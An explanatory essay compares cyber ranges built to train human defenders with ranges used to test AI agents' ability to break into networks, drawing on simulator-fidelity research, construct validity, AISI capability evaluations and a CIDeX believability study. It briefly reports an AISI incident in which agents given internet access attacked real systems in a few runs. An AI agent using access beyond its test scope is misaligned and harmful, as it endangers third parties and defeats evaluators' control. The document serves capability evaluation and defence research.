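# Realism in Cyber Ranges: What Training People Requires and What Measuring AI Agents Requires

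## How a cyber range is used to train people and to test AI agents

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines on which people practise, teach or test attack and defence. The isolation lets them do things that would be illegal or disastrous on a working network. Armed forces, universities and companies use ranges for training, and NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn has held a large annual exercise on one since 2010. More recently, organisations that evaluate AI models have started placing AI agents (language models that can run commands and act on the results) inside ranges to measure how far they can break into the machines there.

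People who run training exercises and people who test AI agents both want a range that resembles a real network, but for different reasons. An exercise has to give trainees practice that helps them at work, while a test has to support a claim about what an agent could do outside the range. A range that is good for training may not be good for testing, depending on how each activity runs in practice.

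### What a range contains

NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page definition from the US standards agency, allows for real hardware, virtual machines or both, together with an imitation internet that carries simulated traffic, web pages and email. *Lessons Learned From Complex Hands-on Defence Exercises in a Cyber Range* (Vykopal, Vizvary and colleagues, 2017) describes Cyber Czech, a one-day exercise that the team had run six times. Its network had about 110 hosts, meaning individual machines and similar devices. Some hosts simulated the public internet, where the attackers were located, along with name and email servers. The rest belonged to the defended organisations. Each organisation's network was divided into four segments, one each for servers that outsiders can reach, staff desktops, internal servers and industrial control systems. The hosts ran services such as websites, some of them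 deliberately vulnerable.

The range captured network traffic in full, every host forwarded its logs to a central server, and a periodic check recorded when a service went down. The scoring system used these monitoring records.

*A next-generation platform for Cyber Range-as-a-Service* (Orbinato, 2021) describes NIST's four types of cyber range, which differ in how they reproduce a network. A simulation range copies the target in virtual machines built from standard templates, which can limit how closely it matches any particular network. An overlay range runs on top of a live network, so it is more realistic, but its hardware costs more and it poses some risk to the live network. An emulation range maps the copied configuration onto dedicated physical equipment and generates traffic across it. A hybrid range combines these types.

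Other writers use "simulation" for something more abstract. *Towards Automated Cyber Range Design* (2023) reserves the word for a model that captures only selected properties of a system. *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (Ukwandu, Ben Farah and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier survey that uses the term similarly, for ranges that are pure software models, which are easy to scale but harder to validate than emulated ones. The difference is large for an AI agent. In a software model of a network, the agent can take only the actions that the modeller defined, whereas on virtual machines it runs real commands on real operating systems and can do anything those systems permit.

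Cyber Czech ran on virtual machines. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests the most capable AI models, also runs its ranges on them. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes physical servers that each host a set of virtual machines, which lets staff include systems other than Linux and lay out the network as they wish.

### A defence exercise from planning to debriefing

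In Cyber Czech, learners worked in blue teams to secure and defend a network against a red team of security professionals. A green team built and repaired the infrastructure, and a white team, or exercise control, wrote the story, set the rules, refereed and gave hints. Locked Shields, the NATO exercise that inspired Cyber Czech, also has a yellow team, which Tallinn University of Technology (2024) lists under situational awareness. Cyber Czech was an exercise for 50 participants across all four teams and trained about 120 learners over six runs, or some 20 at a time, so half or more of the participants were there to run it.

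Months before an exercise, the organisers set the learning objectives, write a background story and draft a scenario of attacks and injects. An inject is an event or task that exercise control releases into the game, such as a journalist's question or a demand from the police. Much of this work is still done by hand. *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description, Generation, and Execution*, by Garg, Boualouache and colleagues, covers 107 publications and describes how expert instructors must script the attack narratives manually. Prospective learners fill in a questionnaire about their skills so that the white team can balance the blue teams. The organisers then hold a dry run, a complete rehearsal on the real timetable with stand-in learners. Vykopal and colleagues warn that the dry run can mislead organisers about scoring if the stand-ins are more or less expert than the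 actual learners.

Learners get time to study the network before any attack. In Cyber Czech, they played an emergency team sent into an organisation with a compromised network. They received a network map and login details, and had several hours to harden the systems before the red team attacked. Locked Shields allows longer. For this year's edition, the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) lists 13 to 21 April for training and familiarisation, and 22 and 23 April for the exercise itself. *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026), from CCDCOE, the NATO centre that organises the exercise, reports more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations. Sixteen teams had to defend an invented country's infrastructure against roughly 8,000 attacks while handling legal questions, forensics and public communication.

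The attack follows the usual order of a real intrusion. In Cyber Czech, the red team scanned for active systems, exploited a publicly accessible service, moved into the internal segments while gaining privileges, and finally tried to shut down a critical application. The foothold is the first machine or account an intruder controls. Lateral movement is moving from there to other machines in the same network. The attack chain is the whole sequence of dependent steps, from first access to final objective. An intruder who fails at one step does not reach the next unless the network offers another route. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, divides the chain into seven stages, with credential theft as a separate stage.

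Vykopal and colleagues had the red team exploit particular vulnerabilities in a fixed order and barred it from other means of attack, so that every blue team had the same workload. Blue teams lost points automatically when a service became unreachable. For successful attacks, a red team member entered the penalty by hand because the amount required expert judgement. Reporting and communication also counted towards the score. Even automatic scoring relies on people. In a manual by NÚKIB, the Czech cyber security agency, the green team works closely with the red team to tell an attacked system from one that has simply broken.

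The day ends with a brief spoken assessment, called the "hot wash-up". Later, the organisers go through the attacks and the timeline in a half-day workshop. Vykopal and colleagues found that participants, especially novices, were still learning at this stage because until then they had seen the effects of the attacks without explanations. A team that scores very poorly can still benefit from the exercise.

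### From hidden strings to whole networks

AI evaluators used other kinds of tests before they turned to ranges. In 2023, Ghanem recalls, many cyber evaluations were graded questions and answers. AISI skipped these and began with capture-the-flag puzzles, a format from hacking competitions. A vulnerable server holds a hidden string, the flag, and whoever returns it solves the puzzle. A computer can grade the answer by matching text, and public competitions provide human results for comparison. But players post their solutions online, the puzzles give no partial credit, and a typical puzzle consists of a few Linux containers that can all connect to one another.

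Such a puzzle doesn't test whether an agent can complete a long chain of steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time, with no second tries, would complete a chain of 32 steps in only about 19 per cent of runs (0.95 to the power 32). Real agents do get second tries, so this calculation understates their success, but it shows why skill at separate steps is weak evidence of the ability to carry out a whole intrusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 report by the testing company Irregular, shows a gap of this kind for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 100 per cent on well-scoped network attack tasks and 59 per cent on scenarios with many stages.

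Puzzles also became too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the newest models solve nearly all of the longest tasks in the institute's suite of self-contained problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company has retired its internal capture-the-flag test because models had saturated it.

Ranges built to train people were the obvious place to start when testing AI agents. Ghanem thinks training is probably the largest market for such infrastructure, and good replicas of corporate networks are otherwise scarce because the people able to build them are busy defending the real ones. Ghanem calls training ranges a good starting point but has reservations about the narrow choice of actions they tend to offer. Some suppliers now serve both markets. Hack The Box, a training company and a partner in Locked Shields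 2026, launched a range for testing AI models in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

### A capability test from prompt to score

In a capability test, an AI agent attacks a range repeatedly so that evaluators can estimate what the agent can do. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports a test on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack chain that ends in full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the chain.

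The agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that passes the model's commands to a computer containing the tools and returns the output. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), for example, ran every model with the same attacking agent design in Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing software. A prompt sets the goal, such as finding a protected piece of data (AISI's example), and the agent then works alone over many steps. Between actions, the scaffold may send the model a standard instruction to continue as it thinks best.

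In AISI's early ranges, the agent starts with access to the network. Ghanem explains that attackers can gain that access in many ways, and that the institute wants to know what an agent can do afterwards. The score therefore does not measure whether an agent can trick an employee into giving up a password.

The run ends when the agent reaches the objective or uses up its budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. On The Last Ones the budget was 100 million tokens, forty times the cap that AISI sets for its shorter tasks. Scores were still rising at that limit, so an agent that failed might have succeeded with a larger budget. Any report of the result should therefore state the budget.

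Counting completed steps gives credit for partial progress, which a flag does not. Ghanem mentions two ways to automate the count, using either checkpoints fixed in advance or automatic graders that review the agent's progress and summarise where it got stuck. The graders help when there are hundreds or thousands of runs to review. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and finished the whole chain in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model averaged 16 steps.

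The machines have to be reset to their starting state between attempts, or a password changed in one run would help or hinder the next. Many attempts are needed because the same agent takes a different path each time. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent, so the 6 completions in 10 by a newer version of Mythos Preview in May were, on their own, weak evidence of improvement. The newer version's 3 completions in 10 on Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before, were better evidence.

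Evaluators have had to keep building new ranges as models solve the existing ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

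### The two side by side

| | Defence exercise | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Teams of people with mixed skills | An AI agent |
| Side played | Defender, against a scripted attack | Attacker, free to choose a route |
| Good outcome | Learners leave better at their work | An accurate estimate, whether the agent succeeds or fails |
| Who may intervene | Exercise control with hints, the green team with repairs | Nobody to help the agent; staff for safety |
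| How often | Once for each group of learners | Many times for each model, from the same starting state |

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents were given internet access to mirror a real attacker's tools and, in a small number of runs, used it against real systems. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and has since added real-time monitoring. Its staff sometimes steer a model through a task, but Ghanem treats that as separate work with qualitative results.

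Running a range many times puts different demands on it than running it occasionally. Cyber Czech ran six times in about three years, with staff (the green team) on hand to fix whatever broke. AISI ran seven models through two ranges for a single comparison, which took 122 runs, or nearly nine per model on each range. A fault that a green team would repair in minutes during an exercise can spoil a whole batch of test runs.

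For anyone reusing a training range to test AI agents, though, the side that participants play matters most. Some training has participants attack, as in capture-the-flag games and Crossed Swords, a smaller exercise the Tallinn centre runs for red teams. But in a defence exercise like Cyber Czech, the attack is fixed and the defenders' response varies, whereas in a capability test the network is fixed and the attack varies. When the red team follows a script, the organisers have little reason to find out what else an intruder could do in their network, or how hard the planned route would be for someone who did not already know it. A capability test depends on knowing both.

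## What realism has to achieve for each purpose

Designers of flight simulators and medical manikins argued about realism, which they call fidelity, long before cyber ranges existed. Following Hays and Singer's 1989 book on the subject, *From Surface Realism to Training Considerations* (2020) defines fidelity as the degree of similarity between the simulation and the target environment.

That definition does not specify which similarities count. *Simulator Fidelity* (Hays, 1980) reviewed the literature for the US Army and found more than a dozen papers, guides and contractors' proposals that used "fidelity" in conflicting senses. Three kinds of fidelity are still in common use, and *From Gaming to Training* (Alexander, Brunyé and colleagues, 2005) defines them.

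Physical fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the look, sound and feel of the working environment. On a cyber range, that could mean a familiar desktop or a control room with the right screens. Functional fidelity is how closely the simulation's responses to people's actions match those of the real equipment. A login server with high functional fidelity rejects a wrong password and records the attempt.

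Psychological fidelity is harder to define. Alexander and colleagues use the term to mean that a simulation produces the stress and fear of the real situation. Hays found other writers who used it for the information a person has to process, or for the trainee's impression that the simulator duplicates the real thing. For a cyber range, the most useful sense is that the exercise makes mental demands similar to those of the real situation, such as having to decide, on partial information, which of forty alerts to follow up. This is separate from whether participants believe in the scenario.

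A simulator can have one kind of fidelity without the others. Hays, in *ARI's Research Program to Determine Training Simulator Characteristics*, gives the example of a real machine with frozen controls, which looks perfect but does nothing. The reverse case is an interactive line drawing that responds correctly to every action. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* mentions a cheaper example of the reverse case, the chicken breast that medical teachers use for practice in guiding a needle into a blood vessel by ultrasound. It looks nothing like a patient but behaves enough like one under the probe.

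### How much training gains from likeness

Transfer of training is the effect of practice in a simulator on later performance in the real task. It can be negative, as when trainees carry over a trick that works only in the simulator. A common measure is the transfer effectiveness ratio, the real-world training time saved for each hour in the simulator:

TER = (Yc − Yx) / X

Here Yc is the real-world training time a group without the simulator needs to reach a set standard, Yx is the real-world training time the simulator group needs, and X is the time the simulator group spends in the simulator.

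Povenmire and Roscoe (1972) measured how many flight hours a ground trainer saved student pilots in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*. Students who trained only in the aeroplane needed an average of 45.42 flight hours to pass their final check. Those who also had 3 hours in the trainer needed 40.26, a saving of 5.16 flight hours, or 1.72 per trainer hour. Students with 11 trainer hours saved 7.49 flight hours, or only 0.68 per trainer hour. The groups were small (9 to 14 successful students each), but the returns clearly shrank. At $16 for a trainer hour and $22 for a flight hour, additional trainer time stopped paying for itself between the fourth and fifth hours.

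The ratio doesn't take appearance into account. If a plain simulator saves as many hours as a lavish one, the extra spending on the lavish one is wasted, and this seems to be roughly the case in medicine. *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviewed 24 studies that compared high-fidelity with low-fidelity simulators for skills including listening to the heart and lungs, surgical technique and resuscitation. Both kinds of simulator were better than no training, but nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for high fidelity, and the average differences were 1 to 2 per cent.

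Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, concluded from similar evidence that medical educators should replace the term "fidelity" with "physical resemblance" and "functional task alignment", and focus on the second. Functional task alignment is the match between what people do in the simulator and what the job requires. This is a position paper with no effect size of its own. Kozlowski and DeShon, who study team training, hold the related view that transfer depends on high psychological fidelity but not necessarily on high physical fidelity.

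Alexander and colleagues describe how Israeli Air Force cadets who practised on Space Fortress, a video game about shooting at a fortress while protecting a spaceship, later flew significantly better than cadets who had not. The game doesn't resemble a cockpit, but it makes players divide their attention under a heavy load, as flying does.

Physical likeness sometimes matters. Hays reports an Army experiment in which people learned to straighten a bicycle wheel. In one comparison, trainees who had used low-fidelity devices did almost as well as those who had used the real equipment. In another, trainees did better if their device physically resembled the equipment, regardless of how it functioned. Hays called the results inconclusive. They probably have little bearing on cyber ranges, because straightening a wheel depends on touch and sight, whereas a network defender uses much the same keyboard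 and screen in an exercise as on the job.

Less realism can even improve training. Hays notes that a simulator, unlike real equipment, can produce more emergencies, compress time, prompt the trainee and adjust the difficulty to the trainee's skill. Flight simulators with very realistic motion have also given novices more information than they could use. Locked Shields likewise packs in more attacks than people would face in their ordinary work. These departures from realism can all help people learn, but they would distort an estimate of what an attacker can do.

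Range builders can seldom calculate a transfer ratio, because nobody can schedule a real intrusion for each trainee after the training. Judgements of realism tend to take its place. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues, 2025) scores ranges on ten criteria, including realism, and sets the weights by having ChatGPT simulate a panel of four experts. Such a score can help a buyer compare products, but it provides no evidence about how trainees perform at work.

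### What a score has to mean

A capability test has no trainee, so transfer of training can't be the standard for it. The nearest equivalent is construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. The ability to break into networks is somewhat similar, because evaluators see an agent succeed or fail on one network and infer a more general ability.

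In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Samuel Messick (1995) argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. On this view, no range is valid or invalid in itself, and the same ten runs can justify one conclusion about an agent but not another.

Messick names two threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, which means that a test leaves out part of the ability it is supposed to measure. Capture-the-flag puzzles, for example, leave out long attack chains. A range on which alarms have no consequences leaves out the ability to work unnoticed, so an agent that noisily probes every machine can score as well as a careful one. Benchmarks can also omit entire capabilities. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities listed in the EU's AI Act and found none that covered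 evading human oversight or self-replication.

The other threat, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when something other than the skill being tested affects the score. It can lower scores, as when poor readers fail a history test because its prose is too difficult, or raise them, as when some candidates already know the passage in a reading test. An agent has the same advantage as those candidates if its training data included a published solution to the range. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies both of Messick's threats to trials of people working with AI tools, where a model's fluent prose can raise scores without any gain in skill.

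In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested two AI agents on part of the network for CIDeX 2025, a large defence exercise in Singapore. Infrastructure faults stopped all six runs after 2 to 5.5 hours. The faults had nothing to do with skill at intrusion, and it is unknown how far the agents would have gone without them.

Another difficulty in the same runs is harder to classify. Eight times over three runs, one agent lost its connection to a machine it had broken into, and each time it broke in again and carried on. Tung and colleagues count this against the agent, because a skilled human tester would have secured a stable connection first. That is fair if connections fail as often on real networks, but if the range made them fragile, the agent lost time to an artefact. Messick warned that people would disagree about what counts as irrelevant, and that the problem is especially acute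 in "authentic" simulations, where a rich setting supplies many clues. For example, a note that an exercise author leaves on a server to help learners understand the story may also show an agent where to go next.

### Sorting the features of a range

Transfer and construct validity suggest a test for any feature of a range. A feature is required for training if changing it changes what trainees can later do, and for measurement if changing it changes what evaluators conclude from the agent's results. A feature can be required for both purposes, one, or neither.

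| | Changes what trainees can later do | Makes no difference to trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the conclusion about the agent | Servers that lock an account after repeated wrong passwords, as the real product would | A forgotten shortcut to the objective, away from the red team's scripted route |
| Makes no difference to the conclusion | A journalist's questions during the attack | The wallpaper on staff desktops |

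Realistic account locking matters for both training people and measuring agents. Defenders who practise on servers that never lock an account don't learn to recognise a wave of lockouts as a sign of attack. An agent that can guess passwords without limit on such servers may get further than it would on a real network.

The journalist matters only to the trainees, whose job includes explaining an incident while they are still dealing with it. The attacking agent never sees the journalist's question. The forgotten shortcut matters mainly for measuring agents. A red team that follows a script never takes it, so it doesn't affect the training exercise unless the learners happen to find it. An agent may well find it and skip half the attack chain, and evaluators who don't notice will credit the agent with skills it never used. The medical evidence suggests that details like the wallpaper add little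 to learning, and an agent that works through typed commands doesn't see them.

These placings are judgements. To settle one, researchers have to vary the feature and hold everything else constant. For training, they would follow two groups of trainees into later work, as Povenmire and Roscoe did with pilots. For measurement, they would run the same agents with and without the feature, which is much easier because an agent can repeat the test from a fresh start. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an experiment close to this, in which AI defenders protected the range against AI attackers. The defenders cut the attackers' success to between 0 and 55 per cent, depending on the scenario. Drawing conclusions about defended networks therefore requires defenders in the range.

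For measurement, the test applies to the conclusion rather than the score. If a slow connection lowers every agent's score by five points, the order of the agents stays the same. *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* similarly argues that a simulation can be called high-fidelity only in relation to a particular research question or training goal. Evaluators of AI agents commonly want to make one of three claims, and each needs a different amount of realism.

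### Ranking, possibility and prediction

Ranking models requires the least realism. A range can be much easier or harder than a real network and still rank the stronger model first, provided that it tests the relevant skills and has no quirks that favour one model over another. The models must also be tested under the same conditions. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests AI systems on web attacks and on what follows a break-in, notes that its results depend on prompts, tools, budgets and the software around the model. Rankings therefore often compare whole set-ups rather than models alone.

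A ranking does need suitable difficulty. Zero Energy is now too easy to rank GPT-6 Astra against GPT-6.2 Astra, since both have perfect records there. AISI expects ranges without defences to stop separating models as capabilities grow. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* addresses this by building the defenders from the same kind of models as the attackers, so that the defenders improve too. This should keep the range hard, but if the defenders change from year to year, old scores are no longer comparable with new ones.

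A single genuine success is enough to show that an attack is possible. For this purpose, the range must be at least as hard as the kind of network the claim is about. It can be harder, because an agent that succeeds despite the extra difficulty would presumably succeed without it. AISI said Claude Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones indicates that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access. AISI would not extend the claim to well-defended networks, because its ranges lacked active defenders and some common security tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts.

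A failure supports a much weaker conclusion than a success does, because the agent may lack the ability, the budget may have been too small, or something in the range may have broken.

Estimating how often an agent would succeed on real networks requires by far the most realism, and it requires more than one range. If networks fall into types, the overall success rate is the average of the rates on each type, weighted by that type's share of all networks. In a hypothetical example, an agent succeeds in 60 per cent of runs on a range that faithfully copies a type that makes up one-fifth of networks, and it would succeed in 5 per cent of attempts on the rest. Its overall rate is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 16 per cent. Although the 60 per cent score is accurate for that range, it is nearly four times the overall rate, and more runs on the same range would not reveal the difference.

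The direct check on such an estimate is whether scores correlate with an outside measure of the same ability, which psychologists call criterion validity. For intrusion, that measure would be results on working networks, which evaluators can attack only with the owners' consent. Until somebody collects such results, testing agents on several dissimilar ranges is a partial substitute. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments with agents that learned by trial and error in simulated networks. In one, defending agents did significantly worse on unfamiliar layouts. The drop may be smaller for a general-purpose language model, whose training isn't limited to one layout, but the finding is a good reason not to quote a success rate from a single network.

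### The case for reusing training ranges

The people who build training ranges want professionals to find them convincing. An argument for using the same ranges to test AI agents starts from their success at this, and it has three steps:

1. Professionals accept the range as realistic.
2. So the range resembles real networks where it matters.
3. So success on the range predicts success elsewhere.

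Range builders take a similar view. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page and datasheet from a security company, says its ranges challenge experienced professionals and are "not synthetic scenarios designed for automated testing". According to the company, the people who designed the ranges carry out such attacks for clients, and every scenario follows a path that worked in a real engagement. SimSpace, another supplier, holds that the realism and isolation it used for training people are now useful for testing AI, although it mostly has AI defenders in mind.

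Both companies sell ranges, so both profit if evaluators agree with them. SpecterOps calls its ranges neutral, meaning that they don't favor any AI model, but it still has a financial interest in whether evaluators consider them a good test. Even so, the companies' claims have considerable merit. People who break into company networks for a living know which obstacles those networks contain, and an evaluator who invents a network from a textbook probably doesn't. AISI, which has no range to sell, thanks SpecterOps for ranges that it calls foundational to its research on long attacks, which is evidence that the ranges are useful to at least one demanding customer.

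A professional's approval of a cyber range is weaker evidence than it seems that the range resembles a real environment. Such approval largely shows what *Measuring what Matters* calls face validity, which means that a test seems at first sight to represent what it measures. Pilots prefer flight simulators that move, and they perform better in them, but *Objective Fidelity Evaluation in Multisensory Virtual Environments* points out that neither fact is evidence that training transfers to a real aircraft. Approval can also depend on who gives it. In *Authentic roles matter* (2026), anaesthetists and intensive-care nurses said that practising in their own workplace helped them apply their skills on the job, whereas obstetric staff in an earlier study cared less about the setting.

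How much weight professionals' approval of a range deserves depends on what they did in it. Participants in a scripted defence exercise, such as those who rated the believability of scenarios at CIDeX for Tung and colleagues, have faced one or two planned attacks, so they cannot vouch for the routes that nobody tried. Experienced attackers who were free to break in by any means have seen far more of what decides whether an attack succeeds, and their approval deserves more weight. SpecterOps can fairly claim that its designers have this kind of experience.

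Even if a range resembles real networks in the ways that matter to a skilled human attacker, different features may matter to an agent. Searching ten thousand files exhausts a person but only uses up tokens for a model, so a network that professionals find hard because of its size may not be hard for an agent. SpecterOps itself relies on a difference of this kind when it says that current models struggle with long attack chains, although the results on Zero Energy have already made that claim out of date.

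Another problem is that the scenarios come from attacks that worked. SpecterOps describes them as its "greatest hits", with known paths to completion. A known path is useful in a test because evaluators can be sure that a failed agent had something to find. But the collection leaves out the networks where the testers failed. An agent that completes such a range has followed the kind of path that once led into a real company, which strongly supports the claim that the attack is possible. To estimate how often the agent would succeed, evaluators would also need ranges modelled on failed engagements, including some with no known way through.

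## Believability and story in training exercises

Organisers of a defence exercise put much of their effort into a story that is meant to help participants learn but changes nothing on the machines. An exercise can teach participants well and convince all of them without showing how hard its network would be for an AI agent to break into.

### What the story does for trainees

The reasoning is clearest in *Skade*, in which Sommestad, Karlzén and colleagues design training for threat hunters, the analysts who search a network for intruders that automatic detection has missed. The design would give trainees a backstory and real-world examples so that they see why the skill matters and work harder at it. The idea comes from Turner and Paris, who list meaning and the right level of challenge among six features of a motivating learning environment.

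Trainees also need an adversary with a consistent purpose if they are to practise reasoning from an intruder's goals. A threat hunter often starts with a guess about what the intruder wants and then looks for traces that fit. The payment systems are a sensible place to start if the adversary is a criminal gang after money, or the control network if it is a hostile state that wants to cut the power.

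Organisers control the pace of an exercise by scheduling its events. Scenarios typically follow a predefined sequence, according to Leitner's (2025) notice of the article *Exploring a comprehensive approach to customize cyber exercises*. A schedule helps organisers keep trainees busy without overwhelming them and cover each learning objective. People tend to control the timing even when software carries out the attack. Holm and Helgeson (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators* that operators of Lore, an attack tool from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, generally schedule damaging actions such as denial of service by hand to suit the scenario. Sommestad and colleagues suggest making hints part of the story too, by presenting them as threat intelligence or as a system administrator's report of something odd.

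All this takes a great deal of expert time. Tung and colleagues estimate that preparing two attack paths for three days of CIDeX 2025, the Singaporean exercise, took up to 30 person-months. The evidence that the story is worth the effort is mostly indirect. Sommestad and colleagues draw on well-established educational research, but they present its application to threat hunting as hypotheses, for a system they had designed but not yet tried with trainees.

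An attacking AI agent doesn't need a schedule, and a schedule would interfere with a test that lets the agent choose its own route and pace.

### How closely an attack has to match a real one

Tung and colleagues follow Hamstra and colleagues in thinking that fidelity helps people learn only as far as it engages them. To be engaged, trainees have to accept the scenario as real enough to act within it, so the adversary's plan must make sense. Tung and colleagues hold that the attack doesn't have to match a real one in every technical detail.

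Attackers in a training exercise have to be easier to notice than the best real ones. The most capable intruders, known as advanced persistent threats, try to stay hidden for as long as they can. Sommestad and colleagues note that attackers spent months inside a Ukrainian power company's networks before the 2015 attack on the grid. If the attackers in a three-day exercise were that patient, the defenders would have nothing to analyse. Tung and colleagues likewise argue that a perfectly realistic attack may be counterproductive if it leaves too few traces.

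Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues (2026), in *AttackMate*, take what seems to be the opposite view, that emulated attacks must be indistinguishable from the behaviour of real adversaries. They are concerned with the logs that trainees study. They ran three attack scenarios with their own tool, AttackMate, and with Caldera, a widely used tool that works through a helper program on the target machine. When Caldera altered a file, the system log recorded the inserted text. AttackMate used a text editor, as a person would, and the log showed only that somebody had opened the file. In another scenario, Caldera ran two commands less than a tenth of a second apart, too fast for anyone typing.

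Trainees who learn to spot such signs are learning to recognise the tool, and this skill will fail them against a human intruder. This would be negative transfer. However, Landauer and colleagues compared logs rather than trainees, so they showed that the traces differ but not that people learn less from the cruder ones. They also did little to imitate the pauses of a human attacker, leaving these to whoever writes the script.

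The two views are compatible. An exercise attack can be shorter, simpler and easier to detect than a real one and still leave only the kinds of traces that real intruders leave. Both views concern what the defenders see, and neither requires the exercise network to be as hard to break into as a real one.

### The questionnaire at CIDeX 2025

Tung and colleagues, who work at the Singapore Armed Forces' cyber range, measured believability to find out whether attacks from AEGIS, a system they had built, could stand in for human-written ones. In AEGIS, language models with full access to a network look for ways through it and try them on the actual machines.

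The network had 46 hosts, divided among four compartments: 4 Linux servers, 7 Windows servers, 30 Windows desktops and 5 network appliances. Over three days, six blue teams each faced three scenarios. Two were written by human experts and were the same for every team. The other was generated by AEGIS. Three teams got AEGIS-generated scenario A, which combined two short attack paths, and the other three got scenario B, which had a single longer path. The teams did not know which of their scenarios AEGIS had generated.

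Participants filled in a questionnaire the next day, during a session where attackers and defenders reviewed the exercise together. The order of scenarios and questions varied between participants to keep fatigue or habit from favouring one scenario. Of the 129 people who had faced a generated scenario, 84 responded, and 75 remained after the researchers removed those with incomplete attendance or invalid identifiers. Each of the 75 rated three scenarios, giving 225 sets of ratings, 150 for human-written scenarios and 75 for generated ones.

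The questionnaire had twelve statements, each with a seven-point scale of agreement, and they formed four scales:

- Perceived learning (two statements) covered understanding of the threat and confidence in one's role during a real incident.
- Engagement (three) covered attention, curiosity about the adversary's next move, and enjoyment.
- Believability (three) covered whether the adversary's strategy felt real, whether its actions followed logically from one another, and whether the attack was a credible threat to the organisation in the scenario.
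- Challenge (four) covered mental load, pressure, setting priorities and technical skill.

Failing to find a difference between two averages doesn't show that they are equal, because a small or noisy study can miss a real difference. Tung and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof the other way round. They expressed the difference between the two kinds of scenario in standard deviations:

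d = (mean for generated − mean for human-written) / standard deviation

They then set bounds of −0.5 and +0.5, or about half a point on the seven-point scale, and tested whether the true difference could lie outside them. The two kinds of scenario count as equivalent if the 90 per cent confidence interval for d falls entirely within the bounds, which rules out both a larger deficit and a larger advantage.

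| Scale | Human-written, mean | Generated, mean | d | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived learning | 5.51 | 5.48 | −0.026 | −0.27 to 0.22 |
| Engagement | 5.40 | 5.44 | +0.040 | −0.19 to 0.27 |
| Believability | 5.69 | 5.66 | −0.032 | −0.26 to 0.20 |
| Challenge | 5.51 | 5.50 | −0.015 | −0.24 to 0.21 |

All four differences are below 0.05, and all four intervals fit inside the bounds. Half a standard deviation is a fairly generous allowance, but the intervals would also have fitted inside bounds of 0.3. A real difference of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation remains possible.

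### How the attacks differed

Tung and colleagues also compared the attacks, using the attackers' written plans, called runbooks. Of the two human-written scenarios, one imitated an advanced persistent threat and the other a criminal group.

| | Generated A | Generated B | Human-written, persistent threat | Human-written, crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts compromised | 3 | 4 | 11 | 28 |
| Phases of the attack chain covered, out of 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
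| Exploits of catalogued software flaws | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Other techniques | 4 | 5 | 14 | 10 |
| Ways of obtaining credentials | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Most moves between hosts from the foothold | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The attacks AEGIS generated used 6 and 8 techniques in total, against 16 and 10 in the human-written ones. AEGIS's attacks had no installation phase, in which an intruder arranges to keep access after a restart or a password change. The human-written scenarios included between two and four such arrangements, known in security as persistence.

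The gap in hosts compromised partly reflects how the attacks spread. Once the human-written attacks controlled the central system that manages accounts, they could spread to many machines at once, whereas AEGIS plans one machine at a time. The crime scenario reached its 28 hosts this way without going more than one move deep, so by that measure it was simpler than either generated attack. It also exploited no software flaws and instead abused the normal workings of Windows accounts, while AEGIS relied on published exploit code.

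Tung and colleagues suggest that simpler attacks may be enough for training, since the extra techniques did not raise ratings. That would save organisers a lot of work.

### Whether belief tracks technical likeness

The same results matter for testing AI agents on training ranges. The attacks differed in how many machines they reached, how many techniques they used and whether they included persistence, but people who had faced both kinds found them equally believable, to within about a quarter of a standard deviation. An attack on three machines and an attack on 28 could both have scored about 5.7. Believability is therefore weak evidence about how an attack works. It is presumably even weaker evidence about the obstacles in a network, since the study compared attacks and not networks.

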